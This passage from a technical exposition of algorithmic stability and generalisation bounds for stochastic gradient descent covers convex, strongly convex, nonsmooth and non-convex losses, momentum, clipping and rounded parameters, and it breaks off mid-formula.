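5. Insert the inequality from step 3. The squared distance is at most ‖v − w‖² − α(2/β − α)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖², which is no larger than ‖v − w‖² when α ≤ 2/β.

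The proof uses convexity only in step 2, to ensure that w is a minimum. It also requires a smooth loss and a plain gradient step. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) covers losses with kinks, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum.

### The bound for convex losses

Suppose the loss on every example is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, and no step size exceeds 2/β. With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws a shared example and δ does not grow. With probability 1/n, it draws the changed example and δ grows by at most 2αₜL, where αₜ is the size of step t. On average, δ therefore grows by at most 2αₜL/n per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives Theorem 3.8 of Hardt and colleagues:

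ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σ αₜ.

One factor of L comes from the length of the gradients and the other from converting parameter distance into a difference in loss. The smoothness constant β does not appear in the bound, but it limits the step size.

With L = β = 1, n = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, the step sizes in one epoch sum to 100, so the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative from 50 epochs onwards, when it reaches 1.

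The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. For convex losses, "train faster" therefore means keeping this sum small.

T is n times the number of epochs, so with a constant step size n cancels and the bound equals 2L²α times the number of epochs. It is 0.02 per epoch for both 10,000 and a million examples. For a fixed number of epochs, the bound shrinks with n only if the step size does. If α = 1/√n, it is 0.02 per epoch at n = 10,000 and 0.002 at a million. The bound falls as 1/n if the number of steps is fixed, but then SGD makes fewer passes over a larger dataset.

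Shuffling gives the same bound. It also ensures that, with a constant step size α, δ grows by at most 2αL per epoch in every run, whereas under sampling with replacement this holds only on average.

With batches of m examples, the changed example supplies one of the m gradients in the average, so it adds at most 2αL/m to the distance. It is also m times more likely to be in the batch, so the bound per step stays the same. But an epoch has m times fewer steps, so the bound per epoch falls by a factor of m unless the step size rises in proportion to the batch size.

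### The order of the examples need not be random

Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) proved in *Select without Fear* that the bound (2L²/n) Σ αₜ on the generalisation gap holds for any batch size and any order of the examples, provided neither depends on the data. The result covers cycling through the dataset in a fixed order and gradient descent on the full training set.

Their proof averages over which example is replaced instead of over SGD's random draws. The batch at each step contains m of the n positions, so only m of the n possible replacements change that batch. Averaging over replacements therefore gives the same factor m/n that random sampling gave before. This is enough to bound the expected generalisation gap, which equals on-average stability.

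Uniform stability can be far too pessimistic when the examples are processed in a fixed order, because it is set by the worst position for the changed example. Nikolakakis and colleagues give the example of a fixed cycle in which the step size decreases during each epoch and then returns to its initial value. If the changed example comes first, it always gets the largest step. Suppose the step size at position t of each epoch is 0.01/t and n = 10,000. The first step is then about 1,000 times the average step, so uniform stability is about 1,000 times larger than the bound on the generalisation gap.

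### Strongly convex losses

If the loss is γ-strongly convex, every step pulls the two runs together. Write f(w) = φ(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖², where φ is convex and (β − γ)-smooth. A step on f is then

G(w) = (1 − αγ) · [w − (α/(1 − αγ)) ∇φ(w)].

The bracketed term is a gradient step on the convex loss φ, which is non-expansive when α ≤ 2/(β + γ). The factor in front shrinks all distances, so η = 1 − αγ. Hardt and colleagues state a weaker factor, 1 − αβγ/(β + γ), in their lemma but use 1 − αγ in the proof of their theorem. The decomposition above justifies 1 − αγ.

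The average distance after a step is now at most (1 − αγ) times the previous average plus 2αL/n. Growth stops when the contraction αγδ balances the increase 2αL/n, which happens at δ = 2L/(γn). The step size cancels. Multiplying by L gives Theorem 3.9, for a constant step size of at most 1/β:

ε ≤ 2L²/(γn), however long SGD runs.

With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002, compared with 0.2 for the convex bound after ten epochs and 0.004 for the exact minimiser of the empirical risk.

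The bound stays constant because the effect of old differences fades. At α = 0.01, each step multiplies the existing distance between the runs by 0.999, so about 37% of the separation caused by the changed example remains after 1,000 steps, and less than 0.005% after one epoch of 10,000 steps. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) explains in the same way why the privacy loss of SGD with added noise stops growing on strongly convex losses, even when the parameter region is unbounded.

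Hardt and colleagues keep w inside a ball by projecting it back after each step, and L is the steepest slope of the penalised loss inside that ball. For a non-negative loss that equals 1 at w = 0, plus a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², the minimiser lies within √(2/μ) of zero. At μ = 0.1 this radius is 4.47, and the penalty adds a slope of up to 0.447. If the original slope is at most 1, the penalty raises L from 1 to 1.447 and the bound from 0.002 to 0.0042.

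Hardt and colleagues also analyse the decreasing step size 1/(γt) for losses between 0 and 1, and obtain the bound (2L² + βρ)/(γn), where ρ is the largest possible loss. The first β/γ steps can be too large to contract the distance between the two runs, and the term βρ/(γn) accounts for the chance that SGD draws the changed example during them. In the example with γ = 0.1 and L = β = ρ = 1, there are ten such steps and the bound is 0.003.

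### Weight decay, projection and averaging

Hardt and colleagues argue that several common training techniques make SGD more stable. Some bring the two runs closer together, while others only lower a constant in the upper bound.

Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − αμ at each step, which is equivalent to adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. On a convex loss, this makes every sufficiently small step a contraction, so the stability bound stops growing with training time. On a non-convex loss, the expansion factor η is only guaranteed to be at most 1 + α(β − μ), so this argument shows contraction only if μ exceeds β.

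Projection onto a convex set, such as a ball, never increases the distance between two points, so adding it leaves the convex bound unchanged. It also keeps w where the loss has limited slope. Proximal steps generalise projection by replacing w with the v that minimises ½‖w − v‖² + αg(v) for some convex function g. They are also non-expansive, and some shrink the distance between points. For example, if g(v) is ½‖v‖², the step divides w by 1 + α, much as weight decay does.

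With a constant step size, averaging the parameters over all steps halves the convex bound. The distance between the two runs' averages is at most the average of the distances between the runs at each step. The bound on that distance grows linearly from zero, so its average is half its final value. In the running example, the bound after ten epochs is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

### Clipping and dropout

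The claims about gradient clipping and dropout rely on lowering L in the upper bound, which does not show that the generalisation gap itself is smaller. Part of the gain also comes from taking smaller steps. If clipping halves every gradient, SGD needs about twice as many steps to travel the same distance, and the bound returns to its old value.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C, so each update moves w by at most αC. But the convex proof also needs steps on shared examples to be non-expansive, and clipping can break this. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) gives a counterexample in two dimensions. In one instance, two runs are a distance 1 apart, the step size is 1, and the gradients are (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.87). The unclipped step leaves the distance at 1. Clipping to length 1 shortens only the second gradient, which changes the difference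 between the two, and the distance grows to 1.24.

Without non-expansive steps, clipping guarantees only that each step adds at most 2αC to the distance between the two runs, even when both use the same example. With C = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound after one epoch of 10,000 steps is 200, compared with 0.02 for non-expansive steps. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) also gives the lack of non-expansiveness as the reason earlier convergence proofs for the privacy loss do not cover clipping.

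Clipping is safe in linear regression with one example per step. Every gradient on a given example points along the same line, so clipping has the same effect as replacing the squared loss with one that becomes linear far from its minimum, which is still convex and smooth.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Hardt and colleagues model it as a random operation on the gradient that multiplies its average length by a factor s, and they replace L by sL in their theorems. Strictly, the replacement applies only to the L that comes from the length of the update, so with s = ½ the bound after ten epochs falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

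The factor s is also optimistic for a mask that keeps each gradient entry with probability s. If the gradient has many entries of similar size, the mask multiplies its length by about √s rather than s, and the bound is about 0.14. Real dropout also changes the loss, because the network computes its prediction without the dropped units.

### How tight the bounds are

A linear loss attains the convex bound exactly. Let w be a single number, let each example z be +1 or −1, and let the loss be −Lzw. Step t then adds αₜLz to w. If the changed example is +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other, each step that uses it widens the gap between the runs by 2αₜL, while steps on shared examples leave the gap unchanged. Averaged over the random choice of examples, the difference in loss at the test point z = −1 is (2L²/n) Σ αₜ.

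The generalisation gap is also large for this loss. If the data are fair coin flips, the population risk is zero for every w, while SGD moves w in the direction that happens to lower the training loss. The expected gap is (L²/n) Σ αₜ, half the upper bound.

*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first lower bounds on the uniform stability of SGD for smooth losses. This is a different group from the one behind the random-label experiment. Their convex construction starts from the quadratic loss ½wᵀAw − y x·w, where x is the input, y is a number and A is a matrix that makes the loss curved in some directions and linear in others.

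- The shared examples all lie in the curved directions, so they never move w in the flat ones.
- The changed example has x = v in one dataset and x = −v in the other, where v is a flat direction, and y = ½ in both.
- Each visit to the changed example moves the two runs α/2 in opposite directions along v. Nothing moves them back, so the average distance after T steps is (1/n) Σ αₜ.

A quadratic has unbounded slope, so Zhang and colleagues make the loss linear outside the region that SGD visits, as in the Huber loss, which is quadratic near its minimum and linear further out. The resulting loss is convex, smooth and Lipschitz.

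For strongly convex losses, they give the direction v curvature γ, with β = 2γ and step size α = 1/(4γ). Each step then shrinks the distance between the two runs by a quarter, and each visit to the changed example adds α. The average distance approaches 1/(γn), and after one step it is above the 1/(16γn) in their theorem.

| Loss | Upper bound (Hardt and colleagues) | Lower bound on stability (Zhang and colleagues) | Lower bound on the worst-case gap (Nikolakakis and colleagues) |
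|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (2L²/n) Σ αₜ | (L/2n) Σ αₜ | (L²/2n) Σ αₜ |
| Strongly convex | 2L²/(γn) | 1/(16γn) | L²/(32γn) |

Nikolakakis and colleagues proved lower bounds on the generalisation gap itself, because a lower bound on uniform stability does not imply a large gap. Their bounds hold for every batch size and every order of the examples chosen without looking at the data, so no such choice can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

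These lower bounds apply to the worst loss and data that the assumptions allow. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2022 published version of their paper, call their setting restrictive because the changed example is orthogonal to all the others. They also note that, in practice, performance on new data does not usually deteriorate as training continues, although a growing bound would suggest that it does.

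Some real data come close to this setting. If a word occurs in only one document, SGD changes that word's weight in a linear text classifier only when it draws that document. Under the logistic loss, though, the gradient shrinks as the model fits the document, so each visit changes the weight less than the last.

Strong convexity removes the stability bound's growth with T, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty that creates it keeps SGD away from a low empirical risk if its strength does not shrink with n. For certain linear models whose inputs vary enough in every direction they span, they prove an on-average stability bound of order 1/n with a penalty as weak as order 1/n⁴. However, their theorem also limits the step size to a multiple of the penalty strength, so it too must be of order 1/n⁴. With steps this small, the ordinary convex bound is also of order 1/n until SGD has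 taken about n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 examples.

### Rounded parameters

The proof that a convex step is non-expansive assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study parameters restricted to multiples of a spacing Δ, with each update rounded to the nearest multiple.

Full-batch gradient descent can then lose uniform stability. With a linear loss, the gradient is constant, and the update can be just under Δ/2 on one dataset and just over Δ/2 on a neighbouring one. The first run rounds every update to zero and never moves, while the second moves by Δ at every step. After T steps the runs are ΔT apart, however large n is.

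In this case, the generalisation gap has a better bound than uniform stability gives. For data that take only two values, Shin and Park prove that the gap is at most 2αL²T/√n, because random datasets rarely fall so close to a rounding threshold. This bound is still worse than the T/n rate without rounding.

For SGD with one parameter, the worst-case stability is of order T/n, as it is without rounding. With two or more parameters, it is of order T²/n, because once the runs differ, rounding can push them further apart at every later step, even on shared examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples gives 0.1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

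## Test error, and losses or optimisers that break the convex proof

Stability limits only the generalisation gap, so a bound on test error also needs a bound on the training loss. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues derive both bounds and choose the step size that minimises their sum.

### Adding training error to stability

The optimisation error is the expected empirical risk of the trained model minus the lowest empirical risk that any parameters reach on the same training set. Stability bounds the gap by ε, so

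expected population risk ≤ expected minimum empirical risk + optimisation error + ε.

The first term on the right never exceeds the lowest population risk. The parameters w* with the lowest population risk do not depend on the training set, so their empirical risk, averaged over training sets, equals their population risk. On each training set, the empirical minimiser has an empirical risk no higher than that of w*. The excess risk is therefore at most the optimisation error plus ε. In the toy problem with examples 0 and 4, the lowest population risk is 2, while the minimum empirical risk on three examples averages 1.33.

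Nemirovski and Yudin proved the classical bound on the optimisation error. Let w° minimise the empirical risk, and let D be the distance from the starting point to w°.

1. A step with gradient g changes the squared distance to w° by −2α g·(w − w°) + α²‖g‖².
2. Convexity gives g·(w − w°) ≥ f(w) − f(w°), and ‖g‖ is at most L. Each step therefore lowers the squared distance by at least 2α(f(w) − f(w°)) − α²L².
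3. Average over the random choice of example, which turns f into R_S, and add up T steps. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so the average of R_S(w) − R_S(w°) over the steps is at most D²/(2αT) + αL²/2.
4. By convexity, the average of the parameters has an empirical risk no higher than the average of the empirical risks.

The averaged parameters have stability αTL²/n, half the bound for the last step. The total is

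D²/(2αT) + αL²/2 + αTL²/n.

The first term falls as the step size grows, and the other two rise. The best step size is α = D√n / (L√(T(n + 2T))), and it gives Proposition 5.4 of Hardt and colleagues: the expected population risk exceeds the expected minimum empirical risk by at most

(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

The table evaluates this for D = L = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Epochs | Best step size | Sum of step sizes | Bound |
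|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 29 | 0.0346 |
| 1 | 0.0058 | 58 | 0.0173 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 69 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.000071 | 71 | 0.0142 |

The classical bound for a single pass is DL/√n, or 0.01 here. The stability bound is √3 times as large after one epoch, and the ratio falls towards √2 as T grows. The stability bound therefore stays within a constant factor of the single-pass bound over multiple passes, where the classical bound no longer applies, but it does not show that extra passes improve the test error.

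Extra passes are safe here only because longer training uses smaller steps, so the sum of the step sizes levels off near 71. With a fixed step size of 0.01, ten epochs reduce the bound on the optimisation error to 0.0055 but raise the stability term to 0.1.

Hardt and colleagues define D as the distance to the empirical minimiser, which changes with the training set and may be far away. The four steps work for any comparison point, so replacing the empirical minimiser with w* gives the same bound on the excess risk, with D now the distance to w*.

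Full-batch gradient descent can reach the same order of excess risk but needs more computation. With a constant step size, its optimisation error falls as 1/T and its stability bound grows as T/n, so the two balance after about √n steps. Each step needs n gradients, so for n = 10,000 the total is about a million gradients, compared with 10,000 for one epoch of SGD.

### A fast method cannot be very stable

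Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent converges at a rate of 1/T² on smooth convex losses, compared with 1/T for plain gradient descent. It cannot also be as stable as gradient descent in the worst case. If it were, its excess risk would be of order 1/T² + T/n, which falls to about n^(−2/3) after n^(1/3) steps, but no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below order 1/√n from n examples on every smooth convex problem.

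Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) prove in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* that, at every step of any iterative method, worst-case stability plus worst-case optimisation error is at least a constant times 1/√n. So if a method has stability s(T)/n and its optimisation error does not depend on n, that error is at least of order 1/s(T). If n is a large constant multiple of s(T)², the stability term is less than half of the lower bound, so the optimisation error must be at least of order 1/√n, which is then of order 1/s(T).

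Gradient descent has stability of order T/n, so it cannot converge faster than 1/T, which is the rate it achieves. For SGD with step sizes T^(−a), the stability is T^(1−a)/n and the optimisation error is at least of order T^(−(1−a)). Chen and colleagues use this to prove a conjecture by Moulines and Bach that the known convergence rate for such step sizes is the best possible when a is between 2/3 and 1. For SGD with a constant step size, the lower bound holds but is loose, because gradient noise prevents the method from converging.

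The theorem takes the worst case of each term separately, over all losses and data distributions in the class, so a method can still be both fast and stable on a particular problem. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound on the sum is also smaller, of order 1/n.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) gives a convex case where both terms are small. The squared gradient norm of a non-negative β-smooth loss is at most 2β times the loss, so gradients shrink as the model fits the data. This means that √(2β × empirical risk) can replace the constant L in the bound on the parameter distance, if stability is averaged over datasets drawn from the data distribution. This factor is 0.14 when β = 1 and the empirical risk is 0.01. If some parameters have zero population risk, SGD with a constant step size reaches an excess risk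 of order 1/n after about n steps, instead of 1/√n. The argument also covers least-squares regression on an unbounded parameter space, where no finite L exists.

### Losses with kinks

The proof that gradient steps on a convex loss never push two runs apart needs the loss to be smooth. The absolute value |w| is convex but not smooth at 0. If two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001 and each takes a step of size 0.1 on this loss, their gradients are +1 and −1, so they cross over to −0.099 and 0.099, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

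Convexity still limits the damage. For a shared example, the difference between the two gradients never points against the difference between the parameters, so the squared distance grows by at most α²‖g − g′‖², or 4α²L². After T such steps the distance is at most 2αL√T. Bassily and colleagues, in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, combine this with the effect of the changed example and bound the average parameter distance by

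4L(α√T + αT/n).

The second term is familiar from the smooth case, but the first does not shrink with n. With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one epoch of 10,000 examples, the bound is 4.04, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss.

A matching lower bound shows that this growth can occur. Every ordinary example has the loss max(0, x₁ − ν, …, x_D − ν) for a tiny ν, where x₁ to x_D are the parameters, and both runs start at zero. The run with only ordinary examples never moves. In the other run, the changed example has a slight slope that pushes every parameter just above ν. Each ordinary example then has a gradient of length 1 along whichever parameter is largest, so SGD lowers that parameter by α and moves to the next. These steps are perpendicular to one another, so after k of them the run is about α√k from zero.

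This example needs at least min(T, 1/α²) parameters, which is 10,000 in the case above, and runs that start exactly at the corner of the loss. Bassily and colleagues note that a random starting point would avoid the corner, and they leave open whether a lower bound can still hold in that case. Their lower bound is on the parameter distance, which can be large even when the generalisation gap is small.

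Smaller steps and much longer training recover the optimal excess risk. With D = L = 1, the sum of the step sizes, αT, must be about √n to keep the optimisation error small, and α√T must be about 1/√n for stability. Dividing the first by the second gives √T ≈ n, so SGD needs about n² steps. For 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 epochs with a step size near one millionth.

The requirement of n² steps comes from the stability argument. The classical proof, which does not require comparing two runs, already shows that a single pass with a step size of D/(L√n) has an excess risk of at most DL/√n on non-smooth losses. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni give examples of overfitting from the second pass onwards, so the instability there is not only a weakness of the proof.

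### Between smooth and non-smooth

Many losses lie between these extremes. Lei and Ying assume that moving w a distance d changes the gradient by at most a constant times dᵖ, with p between 0 and 1. A smooth loss has p = 1. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), used in support vector machines, has a kink, so p = 0. Raising the hinge loss to the power 1.5 gives p = ½.

For the loss |w|^(1+p), two points a distance d apart on either side of zero have gradients that differ by about dᵖ. A step of size α pushes them further apart only if αdᵖ is larger than about d, which means d is below about α^(1/(1−p)). At α = 0.01 this threshold is 0.01 for p = 0 but 0.0001 for p = ½. Each step can increase the squared distance by at most about the square of the threshold, so over 10,000 steps two runs can drift up to about 1 apart for p = 0 and about 0.01 apart for p = ½.

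For 10,000 examples, a drift of 0.01 equals 1/√n, which is no larger than SGD's unavoidable excess risk. Lei and Ying prove that when p is at least ½, about n steps are enough for the optimal 1/√n rate. Below ½, SGD needs about n^((2−p)/(1+p)) steps. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, that is 40 epochs for p = ¼ and 10,000 epochs for the hinge loss (p = 0).

Lei and Ying also relax convexity, requiring it of the empirical risk but not of the losses on individual examples. A step on a single shared example can then push the runs apart. Averaged over the choice of example, however, only the term of order α² can increase the squared distance, so a step multiplies the average squared distance by at most 1 + α²β². With β = 1 and α = 0.01, this compounds to a factor of at most 2.7 over 10,000 steps, compared with more than 10⁴³ from smoothness alone.

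One application is training a classifier to score positive examples above negative ones. With a squared loss, this objective can be written as an average of single-example losses, and the average is convex even though the individual losses are not.

### Momentum

Momentum methods add a fraction θ of the last change in the parameters to each new step. Polyak's heavy-ball method computes the gradient at the current parameters, while Nesterov's method computes it after adding the momentum term and uses a θ that rises towards 1 as (t − 1)/(t + 2). Hardt and colleagues left momentum as an open problem and warned that it might speed up training but worsen generalisation.

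Chen and colleagues analysed heavy ball and Nesterov's method with full gradients on quadratic losses. Heavy ball with a fixed θ has stability of at most 4αL²T/((1 − √θ)n), a bound that still grows linearly with T. Nesterov's method has a bound of 4αL²T²/n. This fits the trade-off between convergence and stability, since a method that converges as 1/T² must have stability of at least order T²/n. They conjectured that the same bounds hold for all smooth convex losses.

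*Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) disproved the conjecture for Nesterov's method. The method's stability parameter can grow exponentially with T, so the resulting generalisation bound becomes useless after a number of steps proportional to log n.

The cause is curvature that varies along the path, which a quadratic loss does not have. Attia and Koren illustrate this with θ = 0.9 and a step size of 1/β, in a repeating pattern of one step where the curvature is at its maximum and two where the loss has none:

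1. The step at maximum curvature brings the two runs to the same point. One step earlier they were a distance d apart, so they arrive with different momentum.
2. In the flat region, momentum carries them 0.9d apart on the next step and 1.71d apart on the one after.
3. The next step at maximum curvature brings them together again, but the difference in momentum is now 1.71 times larger.

At this rate, a difference of 1/10,000 grows to about 1 in roughly 50 steps. Attia and Koren then construct a smooth convex function of one parameter, with flat and curved stretches arranged so that Nesterov's method is subject to a similar pattern. Replacing one example creates an initial difference of order 1/n, which the pattern amplifies.

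The method still converges at its usual rate on these problems, because the loss can be nearly minimal at points that are far apart. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and convergence to it removes the difference. Attia and Koren leave open whether another accelerated method can reach the 1/T² rate with stability that grows only polynomially in T.

Their example is a worst case, and growth on real data can be much slower. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) reports that the measured stability of Nesterov's method grew roughly as √T on subsets of 50 to 400 examples from a breast cancer dataset.

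*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, May 2026) proves that SGD with either kind of momentum is stable on smooth convex losses for any constant θ below 1. The bounds match those for plain SGD up to a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2), which is about 32 at θ = 0.9 and 1,000 at θ = 0.99. They do not require L-Lipschitz losses. With a suitable step size, both methods reach the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n.

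The two results do not conflict, because their settings differ. Attia and Koren use full gradients, a θ that approaches 1 and worst-case datasets, while Lei, Wang and Yuan mainly analyse random gradients and a constant θ, and average over datasets drawn from the distribution. A constant θ does not by itself prevent the runs from growing apart, since the three-step pattern above has one. The pattern relies on a step size of 1/β, which lets a single step close the whole distance between the runs. With a step size a hundred times smaller, the curvature can remove at most 1% of that distance per step, which leaves much less room for this kind of growth.

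### Rounding as an expansive step

Rounding can make a step expansive even when the loss is convex and smooth and the optimiser is plain SGD. This causes the T²/n stability that Shin and Park found for two or more parameters.

Suppose two runs are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), with distances measured in units of the rounding spacing Δ. On a suitable convex quadratic loss, one exact gradient step leaves the first run where it is and moves the second to (0.6, 0.6), so the distance shrinks from 1 to 0.85. Rounding then moves the second run to (1, 1), which increases the distance to 1.41. This cannot happen with one parameter, because two runs that are k units apart are still at most k units apart after an exact step, and rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ cannot add another unit.

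Shin and Park also study stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the result correct on average. This helps full-batch gradient descent, because a change of order 1/n in the gradient then alters the rounded result only with a probability proportional to the size of the change. The bound on the parameter distance therefore shrinks again as n grows.

The drawback is a dependence on the number of parameters d, which exact SGD does not have. Suppose two runs differ by a tiny amount in every parameter. Each parameter then has a small chance of rounding differently in the two runs, which leaves them Δ apart in that parameter. With 10,000 parameters, rounding can multiply the expected distance between the runs by 100. Shin and Park prove that the generalisation gap can grow at least as fast as d^(1/4), even after a single step.

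For SGD with stochastic rounding on smooth convex losses, they bound the average parameter distance by

8αLT/n + min(1, T/n) · √(2ΔαL√d · T).

With L = 1, α = 0.01, d = 10,000 and one epoch of 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.08. The second is 1.41 when Δ = 0.0001 and 0.014 when Δ is 10,000 times smaller. If the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on one parameter, stochastic rounding is non-expansive on average, and the rounding term grows as T instead of T^(3/2).

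These theorems apply to training that stores the parameters in low precision. Much low-precision training instead keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters and rounds only when computing the loss. Shin and Park also assume exact gradients and equally spaced parameter values. Floating-point numbers, which most training uses, are spaced more widely the larger they are, so the results apply only while each parameter stays within a range where the spacing is constant.

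## Non-convex losses: the original bound and its limits

Without convexity, β-smoothness guarantees only that a step of size α multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + αβ. Hardt and colleagues based their non-convex theorem on this bound and on the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it draws the changed example.

### How fast two runs can separate

Suppose every shared example has the loss 1 + cos w for a single parameter w. This loss has a peak at w = 0 and valleys at w = ±π, and both L and β equal 1. A gradient step moves w to w + α sin w. Near the peak, sin w is close to w, so each step multiplies the distance from the peak by about 1 + α. Two runs that start on opposite sides of the peak end up in different valleys, however close together they start.

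Over T steps, the product of the factors 1 + αₜβ is at most exp(β Σ αₜ), because 1 + x ≤ eˣ. The convex bound is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, but here the sum is in the exponent.

Hardt and colleagues therefore require step sizes that never increase and satisfy αₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. The step sizes from t to T then add up to about c log(T/t), so a distance that arises at step t grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc). With β = 1, c = 0.5 and T = 100,000, this factor is 316 for a distance that arises at step 1 and 10 for one that arises at step 1,000. Raising β to 20 increases the factor for step 1 to 10⁵⁰.

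### The wait for the changed example

The earliest differences grow the most, but SGD is unlikely to draw the changed example early. Lemma 3.11 of Hardt and colleagues makes use of this. Let δₜ be the parameter distance after t steps, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. Then for every test point z and every t₀ from 0 to n,

E|f(w_T; z) − f(w′_T; z)| ≤ t₀/n + L · E[δ_T | δ_t₀ = 0].

The number t₀ is not a setting of SGD. It only divides the runs into two groups for the proof.

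1. Until SGD draws the changed example, both runs apply the same updates to the same parameters. The distance δ_t₀ can therefore be positive only if SGD has drawn the changed example within the first t₀ steps.
2. Under sampling with replacement, each step draws the changed example with probability 1/n, so the chance of at least one such draw in t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. Under shuffling, the changed example is equally likely to be at any position, so the chance is exactly t₀/n.
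3. In the runs that draw it this early, the loss at z changes by at most 1. These runs add at most t₀/n to the average.
4. In all other runs δ_t₀ is zero, and the loss at z changes by at most Lδ_T.

If losses lie between 0 and M, the first term is Mt₀/n.

### The non-convex bound

Theorem 3.12 bounds the second term of the lemma and then chooses the best t₀.

1. Start from δ_t₀ = 0. As in the convex proof, the changed example adds at most 2αₜL/n to the average distance at each later step t, which here is at most 2cL/(tn).
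2. The steps after t stretch this addition by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc).
3. Add up these contributions from step t₀ + 1 to step T. Comparing the sum with an integral shows that the average distance is at most (2L/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).
4. Multiply by L and add the first term of the lemma. The stability is at most t₀/n + (2L²/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).
5. Choose t₀. A larger value raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)), where the second term is 1/(βc) times the first.

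The result is

ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) / (n − 1).

The bound in Hardt and colleagues' paper has n − 1 instead of n because of a small approximation in their proof. It is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. The exponent of T is always below 1, so the bound grows more slowly than T.

The table evaluates the bound for L = 1, c = 0.5, n = 10,000 and T = 100,000, which is ten epochs.

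| β | Exponent of T | Best t₀ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 46 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 316 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 3,728 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 7,743 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 35,112 | 3.9 |

The bound is useful at β = 1, but at β = 20 it exceeds 1 and is vacuous. The best t₀ for β = 20 is also larger than n, which the lemma does not allow. By step 35,112, SGD has drawn the changed example with probability about 97%, so the proof can no longer rely on an initial period before SGD sees that example.

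More data helps much less when β is large. For a fixed number of epochs, the bound falls as n^(−1/(βc+1)). With c = 1/2, halving the bound takes 2.8 times as much data at β = 1 and 2,048 times as much at β = 20.

Weight decay of strength μ replaces β with β − μ. To bring the value in the last row below 1, μ would have to be about 13. If the loss equals 1 at w = 0, this penalty keeps the minimiser within 0.39 of zero, so the model can learn little.

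The theorem is still the usual starting point for non-convex stability. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates it unchanged in a review of stability results. The theorem also assumes that no gradient has norm greater than L. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes generalisation in non-convex training as largely unexplored when the gradient noise satisfies only weak conditions.

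### Why the argument fails for full-batch gradient descent

With batches of m examples, each step includes the changed example with probability m/n, so the waiting period lasts fewer steps as batches get larger. In the β = 1 row, if the number of epochs stays at ten, the best waiting period covers about 46 examples for any batch size, which is less than a single step when batches are larger than 46. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the two runs can separate at the first step.

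Hardt and colleagues could not prove reasonable stability for full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses, and they sketched a case in which the two runs end near different local minima. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) gives an explicit example. A model with one parameter w predicts w²x² + wx for input x, and its loss is the squared error against the target y. Half of the shared examples have x = −1 and the other half x = −½, all with y = 1. Their average loss has local minima near w = −0.70 and w = 1.69, separated by a local maximum near w = 0.598.

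The changed example has y = 0, and its x puts the peak of its loss slightly to the left of 0.598 in one dataset and slightly to the right in the other. If training starts close enough to 0.598, the gradients of the shared examples almost cancel. The changed example then determines which way each run moves, even though it contributes only 1/n of the average gradient, so the two runs move into different valleys. The loss at the test point x = −½, y = 1 is about 0.28 in the left valley and 1.28 in the right one. For every n and every constant step size up to 1, the losses at some test point differ by at least ½ after enough steps.

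SGD avoids this problem if its first step is large. At w = 0.598 the two kinds of shared example have slopes of about 0.49 in opposite directions. With a step size of 1, drawing a shared example first moves both runs to about 1.08 or 0.11, well away from the peak. The runs separate at the first step only if SGD draws the changed example, which has probability 1/n. The rest of the argument, that the two runs then settle in the same valley, is less formal.

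The example also depends on the starting point. Because the changed data point contributes little to the gradient, the interval of bad starting points has a width of order 1/n. A random start would rarely land in it.

With decreasing steps, full-batch gradient descent does have a bound. Nikolakakis and colleagues proved that for αₜ ≤ c/t with c < 1/β, the generalisation gap is at most

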